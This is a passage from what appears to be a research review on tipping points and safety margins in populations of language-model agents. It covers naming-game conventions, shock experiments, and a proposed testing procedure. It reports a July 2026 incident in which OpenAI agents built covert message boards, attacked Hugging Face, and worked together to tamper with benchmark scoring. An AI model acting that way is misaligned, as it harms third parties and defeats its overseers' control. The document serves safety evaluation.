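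| Model | Agents | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The figure for Llama 3.1 is zero because its agents abandoned Q without any committed agents, so agreement on Q was not an attractor for them. The other figures are coarse, because one agent is 4 percent of a group of 24 and each figure comes from at most ten runs. The Llama 3 agents also had a memory of three rounds instead of the others' five, so their low figures may not be due to the model alone.

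The two letters have equal payoffs, which would predict a threshold of 50 percent in both directions. Short memories can explain part of the difference. If each agent followed the majority among five random partners, a committed minority of about 17 percent would convert a large group. Some agents would by chance meet three committed partners out of five and switch, making others more likely to switch too.

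The same effect would shrink the safe rule's margin. If agents judge from five random partners instead of the whole population, they switch when at least two of the five take the shortcut. The margin then falls from 250 agents to about 130, and about 30 permanent defectors would eventually make the convention collapse even without a shock.

Bias explains more of the difference, and it is hard to detect by testing agents one at a time. Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose Q and M about equally often. But after two failed rounds of playing M and then Q, they chose M 85 percent of the time, while after two failed rounds of playing Q and then M, they chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Asymmetries like this accumulate as the agents interact.

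### Do the agents know the experiment?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models' training data may have included accounts of such experiments and that the models may simply be reproducing the known result. They described the game to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move, and many predicted that the players would converge.

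Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, pointed out that the models they questioned all assumed a single partner. In a group, agents that just repeated their first successful choice would hinder agreement, because different pairs start with different names. A memorised rule to stick with the winning name also cannot explain why committed minorities succeed, or why Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q on their own. These are good arguments that the interaction matters, but they do not show that the agents would behave the same way in a task that does not resemble a known game.

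Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, independently ran a naming game with twelve other models. At first the agents seemed to agree without negotiating, because they shared a preference among the ten listed names. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer did reliably. Bin Tareaf rated the formation of conventions as the only robust finding from a larger set of experiments on agent societies and called the rest exploratory.

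### Which agents change, and to what

In the original experiments, every agent could meet every other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) gave 10,000 simulated agents fixed partners. They based the simulation on existing records of how four models respond to every possible memory of five rounds, rather than running the models each time. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, the median committed minority needed to overturn the convention was 3 percent of the agents if they occupied the hubs, 16 percent if they were placed at random and 35 percent if they had the fewest links.

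These three figures are nearly the same if one counts links instead of agents. In that network, the best-connected 3 percent of agents have about 16 percent of all link ends, and so do the least-connected 35 percent. In a second network, with links spread more evenly, the medians were 6, 13 and 15 percent of agents, each corresponding to about 13 percent of link ends. Individual word pairs varied widely around these medians. Still, the share of interactions that the committed agents take part in seems a better measure of the margin than their number.

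Fixed partners made conventions easier to overturn in most cases, but not all. When committed agents were placed at random, they had to make up a median of 29 percent of a Phi-4 population to overturn the stronger word if any two agents could meet, but only 13 percent if each agent had four fixed partners. For Llama 3.1, the figure rose from 24 to 31 percent with fixed partners. An analyst therefore cannot assume that a test with random pairs gives a conservative estimate.

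Using many copies of one model does not average out its biases. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), who compiled the records that Passaro and colleagues used, found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that chance matters less as a group of identical agents grows, until the same word wins every time. The winning word depends on the model, and large groups settled on "her" over "his" with two models and on "his" with two others. Changing the base model can therefore move the threshold for all the agents, in addition to switching some of them at once.

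Agents also differ in influence when a group mixes models. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed equal numbers of larger and smaller models from the same family and started each size with a different meaningless label. With 12 agents of each size, the larger model's label won 67 to 83 percent of the time across the four families tested. Three models of similar size from different families won about equally often. So 100 agents running a large model may have more influence than 100 running a small one, though these games had no committed minority and did not measure a threshold.

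The margin also depends on which convention would replace the safe one. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured thresholds for every pair within a set of eight conventions. In one pair, a committed minority of 3 percent could convert DeepSeek agents from the first convention to the second, but the reverse took more than 63 percent. Some changes that no committed group could force directly became possible through an intermediate convention, much like the small steps in Ellison's theory. Fewer than 10 percent of routes with one intermediate needed less total commitment than the direct change. Still, a safe convention that resists a direct change to an obvious shortcut might give way to that shortcut through an intermediate convention that nobody tested.

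### From a naming game to a working platform

None of these percentages can serve as a real platform's safety margin. In a naming game, both names are equally good and the choice has no effect outside the game. On a platform, a shortcut may save time or cause damage, and training may make some agents refuse it no matter how many others take it. Agents also read long messages and instructions, and people can intervene before a change has spread. Even formatting can matter, since one model in Bin Tareaf's tests stopped forming conventions when each agent's character was described in a table instead of a sentence.

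There is evidence that agents also develop joint behaviour outside such games. Passaro and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while working together to tamper with a benchmark's scoring. The incident makes group behaviour a practical concern, but it does not show how many agents would have had to act differently to prevent the tampering.

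The experimental procedure transfers better than the numbers. An operator could copy the platform into a test environment, start every agent on the safe rule, commit a few agents to always taking the shortcut, and add more of them until the others followed. The operator would need to repeat the test with the committed agents in different positions, on different base models, and with each plausible shortcut.

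## Shock experiments on language-model agents

Researchers have disturbed language-model agents by making some of them give wrong answers, removing shared resources, inserting text into their conversations and adding agents that never change their positions. In most of these experiments, researchers measured how much worse the agents performed during the disturbance. To find out whether the agents have moved to another stable state, a researcher has to end the disturbance, remove whatever it left behind and keep observing the agents.

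### Teams with faulty members

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) reports tests of six systems of cooperating agents on four tasks. The researchers introduced mistakes into some agents' answers and measured the drop in the team's performance. The drop was smallest, at 5.5 percent, when one agent passed work down to two others who also consulted each other. The other two structures were a one-way chain and a group of equals; one lost 10.5 percent and the other 23.7 percent. Two defences, letting agents challenge one another's output and adding an inspector to correct messages, fixed up to 96.4 percent of the errors.

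Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, varied the amount of failure. Their agents discuss a question for several rounds, and in each round every agent has the same independent probability *p* of giving a random answer. If *F(p)* is the team's accuracy at that failure rate, they define its resilience as

*R* = (1/*F*(0)) ∫ *F(p)* d*p*, with *p* running from 0 to 1.

Zhou and colleagues built 30 randomly wired teams of agents, gave them chess problems that required a legal move, and measured their accuracy at six failure rates. Resilience rose with the number of agents and the number of links between them. When both numbers were fixed, a hierarchical team scored higher than a centralised one, and rewriting the agents' instructions also helped. They then trained a language model to design more resilient wiring for a given number of agents and links.

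This index measures lost performance and can hide a threshold. A team whose accuracy declines steadily to zero as *p* rises to 1 has a resilience of 0.5, and so does a team that keeps full accuracy up to *p* = 0.5 and then fails completely. A team that always guesses scores 1, because failures cannot make it worse. The failures are also independent, so the test does not cover a faulty update that affects every agent built on the same model.

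*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) compares teams of language-model agents with a classical limit from computer science. In the standard setting, where faulty members may send any message, even lies, a network can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty. On tasks that included school mathematics, the agents often remained reliable beyond that limit. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers the worst possible deception and gives honest members no independent way to check a claim. An agent that can redo the arithmetic can check its neighbours' answers.

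Alternative stable states can appear only in a system that carries something over from one step to the next. A team of agents that starts every question from scratch carries nothing over, so it has no earlier state to return to or escape from.

### An orchard with a saboteur

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a harvesting game. Players picked apples from six trees. Apples grew back at a rate that depended on how many remained on the tree, but a tree disappeared permanently if someone took its last apple. Every game included a bot that harvested unsustainably. The researchers added one, two or three sudden losses, each of which removed apples with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 from trees that had more than one apple. Half the groups could communicate.

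The resilience score combines four indicators: apples left, trees left, how equally the players ate and how long they waited between apples. The researchers divide each indicator's value in the disrupted game by a baseline, during both the decline and the recovery, so that 1 means no loss. (The published formula multiplies integrals by durations, which would not give 1 for an undisturbed group, so the score presumably uses averages.) The score combines loss of performance and recovery in one number, so a deep, brief loss can score the same as a shallow, long one.

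People scored high in nearly every scenario, with or without communication. As the losses became more severe, the GPT-4 agents' scores fell sharply if the agents could not communicate and less if they could, but the scores stayed below the human level. Only people played a version with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth, because the GPT-4 groups usually used up all the apples within 250 steps. The human groups ended that version with about 60 percent of the trees.

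The comparison does not isolate the effect of the shocks, because it scores all the groups against one baseline. If the baseline is 30 apples, a group that normally keeps 40 and drops to 36 scores 1.2, while a group that normally keeps 20 and loses none scores 0.67. The GPT-4 agents also tended to take the last apple from a tree, which would ruin an orchard even without a shock. The orchard then stays empty only because the rules of the game make the loss permanent. To learn whether the agents' behaviour had settled into a new state, the researchers would have to replant the trees and see whether the agents stripped them again.

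*Human Values Matter* (2026) estimates recovery without applying a shock. Its simulated communities of language-model agents grow and shrink with shared resources. In the larger of its tests, each community started with 100 residents. The correlation between a community's size in successive rounds was 0.985 in one condition and 0.958 in another where the agents lacked one of the values under study. The formula for critical slowing down converts these correlations to return times of about 66 and 23 rounds. The paper interprets the lower correlation as a larger margin to a tipping point. But a steady rise or decline in population also produces a high correlation, and as the forest model showed, return time does not necessarily indicate the distance to a threshold.

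### Text injected into a loop

Many agents run in a loop, where the model's output becomes part of its next prompt. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) measured how much inserted text it takes to move such a loop to another state, and whether the loop stays there. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, continued a piece of writing for 30 steps, with each output added to the transcript. At step 15, Kaplanski inserted a passage that resembled the loop's writing. The dose was the passage's length in tokens, which are chunks of text averaging about three quarters of a word.

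The state of such a loop is a long text, so the experiment needs a rule for when two texts count as the same state. Kaplanski converted the last 4,000 characters of the transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's content, and used an algorithm to sort the embeddings into 12 clusters. The cluster at the last step is the run's end state.

With no injection, two runs from the same starting text ended in different clusters 34.7 percent of the time, because the model's choice of words is partly random. An experimenter who ignored this rate, called the stochastic floor, would attribute to the shock differences that would have arisen anyway. The preprint gives a 95 percent interval of 31.0 to 38.6 percent, which is too narrow because it treats 600 comparisons as independent. The 200 unshocked runs, in groups of four, yield only 300 distinct pairs, and those pairs share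 runs.

| Tokens injected | Ended apart from an unshocked run | Excess over the floor | Changed cluster at once and ended in the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 120 | 63.0% | 28.3 points | 9.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

Each row comes from 200 runs. Three statistical methods gave estimates of 36, 41 and 52 tokens for the dose at which half the runs end apart, an outcome Kaplanski calls raw switching. Most of the runs that end apart at about 40 tokens, or two sentences, would have done so anyway, so a dose of that size redirects fewer than half the runs. The dose estimate is uncertain, with an interval of 8.5 to 242 tokens, because the starting texts came from only five families. Off-topic passages had no visible effect, and 22 to 26 percent of the runs that received them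 ended apart.

Lasting moves were much rarer. At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster at the injection. Of these, 32 ended in the cluster they had jumped to, 13 returned to their original cluster and 24 ended somewhere else. So 28 percent of all runs left their original cluster at the injection and were still outside it at the end. The preprint's headline figure for this is about 36 percent, which cannot come from the same clustering, because only 34.5 percent of the runs changed cluster at the injection.

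#### Memory and the traces of a shock

In those runs, the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters of its transcript. When Kaplanski let it keep the whole transcript, the share of runs that escaped their original cluster passed 50 percent at about 400 tokens and levelled off at 75 to 80 percent from about 1,500 tokens. The share that ended in the cluster they had jumped to was 51 percent at 1,500 tokens, 32 percent at 2,000 and 41 percent at 3,000. After 50 more steps, all three shares were between 46 and 53 percent, so the dip at 2,000 tokens had mostly disappeared.

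Kaplanski proposes that a loop with limited memory drifts back because it loses the injected passage after 10 to 15 steps, while a loop with full history processes the passage again at every step. If so, the high escape rates are not evidence of a second stable state. A passage that stays in the prompt acts more like a lasting change in conditions, such as phosphorus that stays in a lake's soil, than a brief shock.

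The runs with limited memory do not settle the question either, because they end 14 steps after the injection. By Kaplanski's account, the injected passage had been out of memory for a few steps at most by then. It may still have been there, since the transcript reached about 10,000 characters by step 15, or roughly 670 per step, and at that rate new text takes 18 steps to fill the memory. A proper test would continue the limited-memory loop well beyond 18 steps after the injection. The 50-step extension did not test this because it used the full-history version.

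Some loops replace the transcript with each new output. When the injected passage overwrote the transcript, nearly all of these runs switched. When the model saw the passage for one step but the loop kept the model's own output, only 12 to 32 percent of runs switched. Overwriting is a shock to the state, but the outcome is weak evidence about basins, because a loop that paraphrases whatever text it holds will go on paraphrasing the new passage, as a ball on level ground stays wherever someone puts it.

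All these rates depend on the clustering. With three different methods, the share of runs that jumped at 400 tokens and stayed in the new cluster was 10, 16 and 39.5 percent. When Kaplanski fitted new clusters to the original and extended runs together, the rate at 1,500 tokens fell from 51 to 19 percent for the same runs at the same step. The preprint has one author, who repeated some of the work on only one other model, GPT-4.1 nano, which is also a small and now old OpenAI model. The loops also had no task to complete, so a change of cluster is a change in the text's subject or style, with no direct bearing on safety. The procedure of comparing shocked runs with pairs of unshocked ones can be used on current agents, but the figures of 40 tokens and 35 percent do not carry over to them.

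*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports an experiment in which several agents talked for 200 rounds and their conversation became less varied. At regular intervals, the researchers added unrelated passages to the agents' prompts without saving them in memory. In all three runs, the passages changed the conversation for a while, but it then recovered to its earlier narrow range. The result may not extend to relevant text. In Kaplanski's main experiment, relevant text moved the loop but off-topic text did not.

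Errors can outlast their cause in agents that carry out long tasks. In the 22 experiments of *World Model Science* (2026), greater stress turned isolated mistakes into persistent errors that spread to later steps. The experiments showed no sharp critical level of stress, so they do not establish a threshold between two states.

### Groups that stay changed

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing for alternative stable states. Each of 50 agents supports one of two opinions. At every step, a randomly chosen agent sees what all the others support and chooses which opinion to support. The agents have no memory, even of their own last answer, so the past can affect the group only through its current opinions.

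The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini, on 100 pairs of opinions, on topics ranging from cats versus dogs to immigration policy. They disturbed a group by adding stubborn agents that always supported one side, then later removed them. For a pair of positions on gender and biological sex, 35 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion, and the change lasted after they left. For renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents shifted the group's opinion only while they were present.

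A simple equation accounts for the difference. Let *m* be the share of agents on one side minus the share on the other. The probability that an agent chooses the first side is close to

*P(m)* = ½[1 + tanh β(*m* + *h*)]

where β is the strength of conformity and *h* is the model's own leaning in this setting. A large group settles where *m* = tanh β(*m* + *h*). It has two stable states if β is above 1 and *h*, ignoring its sign, is below √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

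For example, with β = 2 the limit on *h* is 0.27. If *h* is 0.1, about 99 percent of the agents support the favoured opinion in one stable state and about 4 percent in the other. The threshold between the two states is 40 percent. In a group of 50, a shock has to switch about 30 agents at once to overturn the favoured opinion, and about 18 to restore it. However, 15 stubborn agents are enough to overturn it if they stay until the rest have changed, because they keep influencing the others. De Marzo and colleagues report that stubborn agents can sometimes do this when they make up less than 10 percent of the group.

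In a finite group, random choices eventually undo the change. For the example above, the equation implies that this takes about 56,000 rounds on average, where a round is 50 updates. With 100 agents, it takes roughly 100 million rounds. A small test group may therefore recover on its own from a state that would in practice trap a large one.

De Marzo and colleagues estimate that more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs allow two stable states with Google's Gemma 3 27B, and about 30 percent with GPT-5 mini. They checked the equation by starting groups with 95 percent of agents on the disfavoured side, using 20 pairs per model and ten runs per pair. The equation correctly distinguished the pairs where groups stayed on that side from those where they returned to the favoured side.

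They also raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents in small steps, and the groups switched at different points in the two directions. This hysteresis is weaker evidence, because a slow response can produce the same gap even if there is only one stable state. The groups had 50 updates to adjust after each change. If an update is one agent's reply, as it is elsewhere in the paper, more than a third of the agents would typically not have replied by then.

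The test with withdrawn agents does meet the standard for alternative stable states, because the group remains changed under its original conditions after the stubborn agents are gone and nobody remembers them. The result is narrow, though, because the agents know only how the others voted and their answers have no consequences. Agents with a task, instructions and evidence of their own might conform less. The study's term for the changed state, "misaligned", means only that the group opposes the opinion it would reach from an even split. *Emergence World* (2026) describes a platform better suited to a realistic test, since it runs societies of agents continuously and can expose them to phishing, sudden scarcity or failing infrastructure.

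### A recent model near a boundary

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, studied groups of 20 agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model than those in Kaplanski's loops. The agents chose among 16 positions for 18 rounds. One position gave a bonus that represented oversight, and a distant one gave the highest competing reward. Qian tested nine combinations of the bonus and the competing reward, with eight runs of each.

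When the bonus exceeded the highest competing reward, every agent usually chose the bonus position. When the competing reward was much larger, the groups gathered at or near its peak. Between these extremes, chance could decide where a group ended. With a bonus of 6 and a top reward of 8.4, seven groups ended near the reward and one ended almost entirely at the bonus position, so 7 of the 28 pairs of runs (25 percent) ended in different places without any shock. No pair did so in the three combinations where all the agents chose the bonus position. A stochastic floor therefore applies only to the conditions in which it was measured, and it can rise near a boundary between outcomes.

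Qian varied the payments between runs but did not disturb any group that had already settled, so the experiment does not measure how large a shock either outcome would survive. Eighteen rounds are also too few to tell whether the exceptional group would have stayed where it was.

The paper suggests that interventions on such groups either switch them to another attractor or have no effect. In a comparison that Qian labels exploratory, raising the bonus by 0.5 had no effect, while lowering the reward setting by 0.5 brought all eight groups to the bonus position. But 0.5 was 8 percent of the bonus and 71 percent of the reward setting, so the two interventions differed greatly in strength.

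## Putting a number on a platform's safety margin

Companies that run many AI agents together have no standard method for measuring how large a shock the whole group can absorb. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe parts of such a method in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. They recommend simulating the entire system, disturbing it, repeating the runs, and adding agents to look for tipping points. The main reason to test the assembled system is that agents that each pass their own tests can still fail together, often only after many rounds of interaction (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

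An operator could combine this advice with the methods researchers use for lakes and power grids. The result would be a proposed procedure, not a standard one, and would need testing. In a hypothetical example, a company runs 1,000 agents that pay its suppliers' invoices, and the safe rule is that a second agent checks each payment before it goes out.

### Defining the bad state

The operator first needs to define a bad state that anyone can recognise from the records, such as a full day on which more than half of the payments go out unchecked. It should fix this definition before the tests, so that nobody can change it after seeing the results. The platform's full state also includes the agents' memories, the messages waiting for them and any notes they share. The operator should save these texts too, because two copies of the platform with the same share of unchecked payments can develop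 differently if the shared notes in one of them recommend skipping checks.

Payments are easy to count, but some bad states, such as an agreement among agents to mislead a supervisor, appear only in text. Operators often use another language model to classify such text. Reid and colleagues advise comparing its judgements with people's, and repeating the comparison whenever the models, the tasks or the links between agents change. Small classification errors matter when failures are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy runs would add about five false failures to a test of 500 runs.

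### What changed before the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident, mentioned earlier, shows how much the choice of variables matters. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but on July 8 some began leaving messages for one another on a shared server for software packages. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used this message board joined the attack.

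Tracking the number of agents on the board would have revealed the change early. The number reached 53 within three hours of the first message, about two days before an agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share of the board's agents that took part in the attack was a more specific signal but came much later, rising from about 20 percent to over 90 percent on July 11, when the attack was already under way. Benchmark scores would probably have shown little, because by July 13 the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

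An average over all the agents would also have made the change harder to see, since only a small minority reached the board. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed there came from the 22 percent of ExploitGym tasks that no model has solved. Separately tracking the agents stuck on those tasks would have made the change clearer. Simple counts can also hide a rise in serious cases. In one of the training runs behind the model that drove the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, while the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

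A signal is useful only if someone acts on it, so an operator should decide in advance which readings will stop a run. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an earlier message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On July 4, heavy traffic from agents brought the package server down. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

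The incident does not show that the agents had two stable states. Activity on the board fell steeply on July 12 because many runs ended at once, not because the agents went back to working alone. OpenAI had erased the earlier board on July 6 by replacing the server, and agents had built a new one by July 8. This looks like a system returning to its attractor after a shock, but the agents were new, OpenAI had blocked some routes through the server, and the likely causes of the board remained: impossible tasks, a shared server and a model that OpenAI had trained while an earlier board existed.

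If agents always build a board under these conditions, working separately may not be a stable state. To find out, researchers would have to start matched groups of agents with no messages, a few, or many, and see whether messaging dies out below some starting number.

### Choosing the shocks

Shocks with different causes need different units. *MA-Mesh* (2026) disturbs teams of agents by shutting agents down or by corrupting their prompts or the messages between them. The operator of the invoice platform could count the agents switched to skipping checks and the false messages inserted, and measure the percentage of computing capacity lost. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) grades unreliable tools by the probability that a call fails, which is 25 to 30 percent at the heaviest level. A raised failure rate counts as a shock, rather than a change in conditions, only if it ends at a stated time.

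The operator then has to give each kind and size of shock a probability. Logs are the best source for common shocks, if they are complete. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log agent incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. Experts have to estimate the probability of shocks too rare to appear in logs.

*When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) states the distribution of its stresses, which is rare. Its researchers wrote 50 questions about banking risk and made ten stressed versions of each. They drew the severity of each kind of stress from a normal distribution with a stated mean and spread, cut off at 0 and 1. Stating the distribution is enough to make an experiment repeatable, but a safety margin also requires the probabilities to match what happens on the platform.

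Suppose we estimate from the invoice platform's logs and expert judgment that it has about 20 shocks a year. Of these, 70 percent are tool outages, 27 percent are bursts of false messages, and 3 percent are faulty model updates that make 200 to 400 agents skip checks at the same time.

### Running the copies

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many communication faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for on a live platform, so researchers inject them and compare matched runs. The operator would copy the platform in pairs, start both copies in each pair from the same saved moment of normal operation, and apply a shock to one of them. Different pairs should start from different moments, because a shock may do more damage on a busy day. The copies need the same models, prompts, tools, memories and safeguards as the live platform. Reid and colleagues warn that rewording a prompt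 or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent.

Some of the software for this already exists. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can inject faults into messages, model calls and tool calls, and saves aligned records of the shocked and unshocked runs. Users still have to compare the records by hand.

The unshocked copies measure the stochastic floor, which is how often a copy ends in the bad state without a shock. Suppose that six of 500 shocked copies end in the bad state and none of 500 unshocked copies does. If the shocks made no difference, all six failures would fall among the shocked copies only about one time in 65. This is fairly good evidence that the shocks matter, although by the rule of three the floor could still be as high as 0.6 percent.

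Operators must also isolate the copies from one another, both for safety and because the usual error formulas treat each copy as an independent trial. OpenAI intended its ExploitGym agents to run separately, but a shared server connected them. If 500 copies of the invoice platform shared such a server, a failure in one could spread to others, and the test would contain far fewer than 500 independent trials.

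This test needs a million agents running for weeks, in 1,000 copies of 1,000 agents each, so cost is a serious obstacle. Smaller copies would be cheaper but could make the platform look safer than it is, because a small group can drift out of a state that would trap a large one. An operator might explore with small copies, run fewer full-size ones and accept a wider margin of error. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a shortage of realistic, reproducible test environments already holds back research on agents that act for different people or organisations.

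### Waiting for the outcome

The operator ends each shock at a stated time, restores the models, deletes any false messages and keeps watching the platform. Ordinary agent tests are too short for this. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) puts standard benchmarks at 10 to 20 steps and extends its own beyond 50 so that pressure on the agents can build up. *Emergence World* reports that drift and lock-in can take days or weeks to appear.

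A sensible rule is to keep observing the copies until the number in the bad state stops changing. Suppose that 31 of the 500 shocked copies are in the bad state one day after the shock, nine after a week, six after two weeks and the same six after four weeks. Twenty-five of the 31 were only slow to recover. The last six may have settled into another stable state, though they could still be recovering even more slowly. Stopping after one day would have overestimated the rate of lasting failure about fivefold.

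The 25 copies that recovered may still have done serious harm. If the company cannot get its money back from a wrong payment, even one day in the bad state is too much. Survivability is then the right measure, and at least 31 runs, or 6.2 percent, count as failures.

### Six failures in 500 runs

The results by kind of shock might look like this:

| Shock | Runs | Ended in the bad state |
|---|---|---|
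| Tool outage | 348 | 0 |
| Burst of false messages | 137 | 1 |
| Faulty model update | 15 | 5 |
| All shocks | 500 | 6 |

The estimated failure rate is 6/500, or 1.2 percent, so the estimated basin stability is 98.8 percent. With so few failures, the Wilson interval is a better guide to the sampling error than the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It contains every failure rate *f* that is reasonably compatible with the observed share *p*, meaning that

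|*p* − *f*| ≤ 1.96 √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*N*)

For six failures in 500 runs, the 95 percent interval is about 0.6 to 2.6 percent. The simpler method gives 0.2 to 2.2 percent, which is too optimistic at both ends.

If the 20 shocks in a year are independent and the platform recovers fully between them, the probability of getting through the year without a lasting failure is 0.988²⁰, or about 79 percent. The interval for the failure rate gives a range of 59 to 90 percent for this probability. If a single day in the bad state counts as failure, the estimate is at most 28 percent. For the probability to reach 95 percent, no more than about one shock in 390 could cause a failure, and showing this would take about 1,170 runs with no failures.

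The range of 59 to 90 percent covers only sampling error. Five of the six failures came from faulty updates, which the operator assumed to be 3 percent of all shocks. If the true figure is 6 percent, the overall failure rate rises to about 2.2 percent and yearly survival falls to 64 percent. More runs would not reveal this mistake, because they would draw shocks from the same assumed distribution.

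The formula also makes the strong assumption that the platform recovers fully between shocks. Twenty shocks a year is one every 18 days on average, but randomly timed shocks sometimes come close together. If the platform needs ten days to recover, another shock will arrive within that time after about 42 percent of shocks. If it needs one day, the figure is about 5 percent. The operator therefore has to estimate the independence time before using the formula, and test pairs of shocks if that time is long.

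Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when there is less reason to trust the simulation. A factor of three would raise the rate here to 3.6 percent and lower yearly survival to 48 percent. The factor makes doubt about the simulation explicit, but choosing its size is a matter of judgement.

### Searching for the worst shock

The 79 percent does not measure the platform's safety against an adversary who picks the worst shock. Suppose that three of the platform's agents assign work to all the others, and that corrupting these three always leads to the bad state. A random choice of three agents out of 1,000 would hit exactly those three about once in 166 million tries, so a test with random shocks would almost certainly miss them, while an attacker who knows the platform would need only one attempt. Attackers can also try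 again and learn from each failure, so their shocks are not independent draws from any fixed distribution.

Influence on the ExploitGym message board was similarly concentrated. Wijk and colleagues estimate that a single agent sent about 10 percent of all work assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to that agent.

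The operator therefore needs a separate search for the minimal critical shock. Because identical shocks can have different outcomes, it could define this as the smallest shock that leaves at least half of 20 copies in the bad state. The testers would start with a shock that causes failure, remove agents or messages until the shock no longer causes it, and then repeat this with a different shock. Reid and colleagues consider adversarial tests better suited to rare failures than many repetitions of normal operation. They also advise that the testers work independently of the developers or be rewarded for finding real faults.

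As in a power grid, the search gives only an upper bound on the safety margin. Language makes the search harder because a message's effect depends on its wording. "One false message" covers an immense number of possible shocks, and one that nobody tried might be enough to destabilize the platform.

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) proposes a related measure called stress capacity, the highest level of stress at which a system still makes acceptable progress on its task. Stress capacity is easier to measure because the test can end with the task. But it doesn't show whether a failed system would recover after the stress was removed, so it cannot replace the search.

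### Repeating the test

The measured margin applies to only one version of the platform. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that it is not enough to establish a security guarantee once, because several seemingly unrelated changes can combine to open a gap. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) describes a proposal to keep testing agents on new scenarios for as long as they are in use. The invoice platform's 79 percent is a projection for the present version running unchanged for a year, which won't happen if the platform changes its model every month.

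The operator cannot safely estimate a new version's safety margin from the size of the change. If Qian is right that an intervention either switches a group to another attractor or has no effect, halving a rule change may not halve its effect.

Comparing versions takes more runs than the original test. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the failure rate has doubled from 1.2 to 2.4 percent, the operator would need about 1,900 shocked runs of each version. Before running a full test, the operator can use fewer runs to repeat the smallest shocks that brought down the previous version. If even smaller shocks bring down the new version, the margin has shrunk.

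### Can anyone trust the number?

The copies may behave differently from the live platform. In preliminary experiments after the July incident, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. A failure rate from the original test setup could therefore greatly overstate the risk in those products. A copy with stronger safeguards than the live platform would understate the risk, which is more dangerous, and a safety factor of three would not cover a 100-fold error.

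Adding detail to the copies does not necessarily solve this. Reid and colleagues point out that a more complex simulation looks more realistic but is harder to match to a particular deployment. One option in *AI Sandboxes* (2026) is a digital twin, a virtual copy linked to data from the real system.

An operator could check such a copy by applying the same small, harmless shocks to it and to the live platform. Netflix pioneered this kind of deliberate disruption, known as chaos engineering, and *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (2025) proposes it for language-model agents. The copy is wrong if the two recover differently, but even if they recover alike, its threshold could still be in the wrong place, because small shocks only test its accuracy near normal operation.

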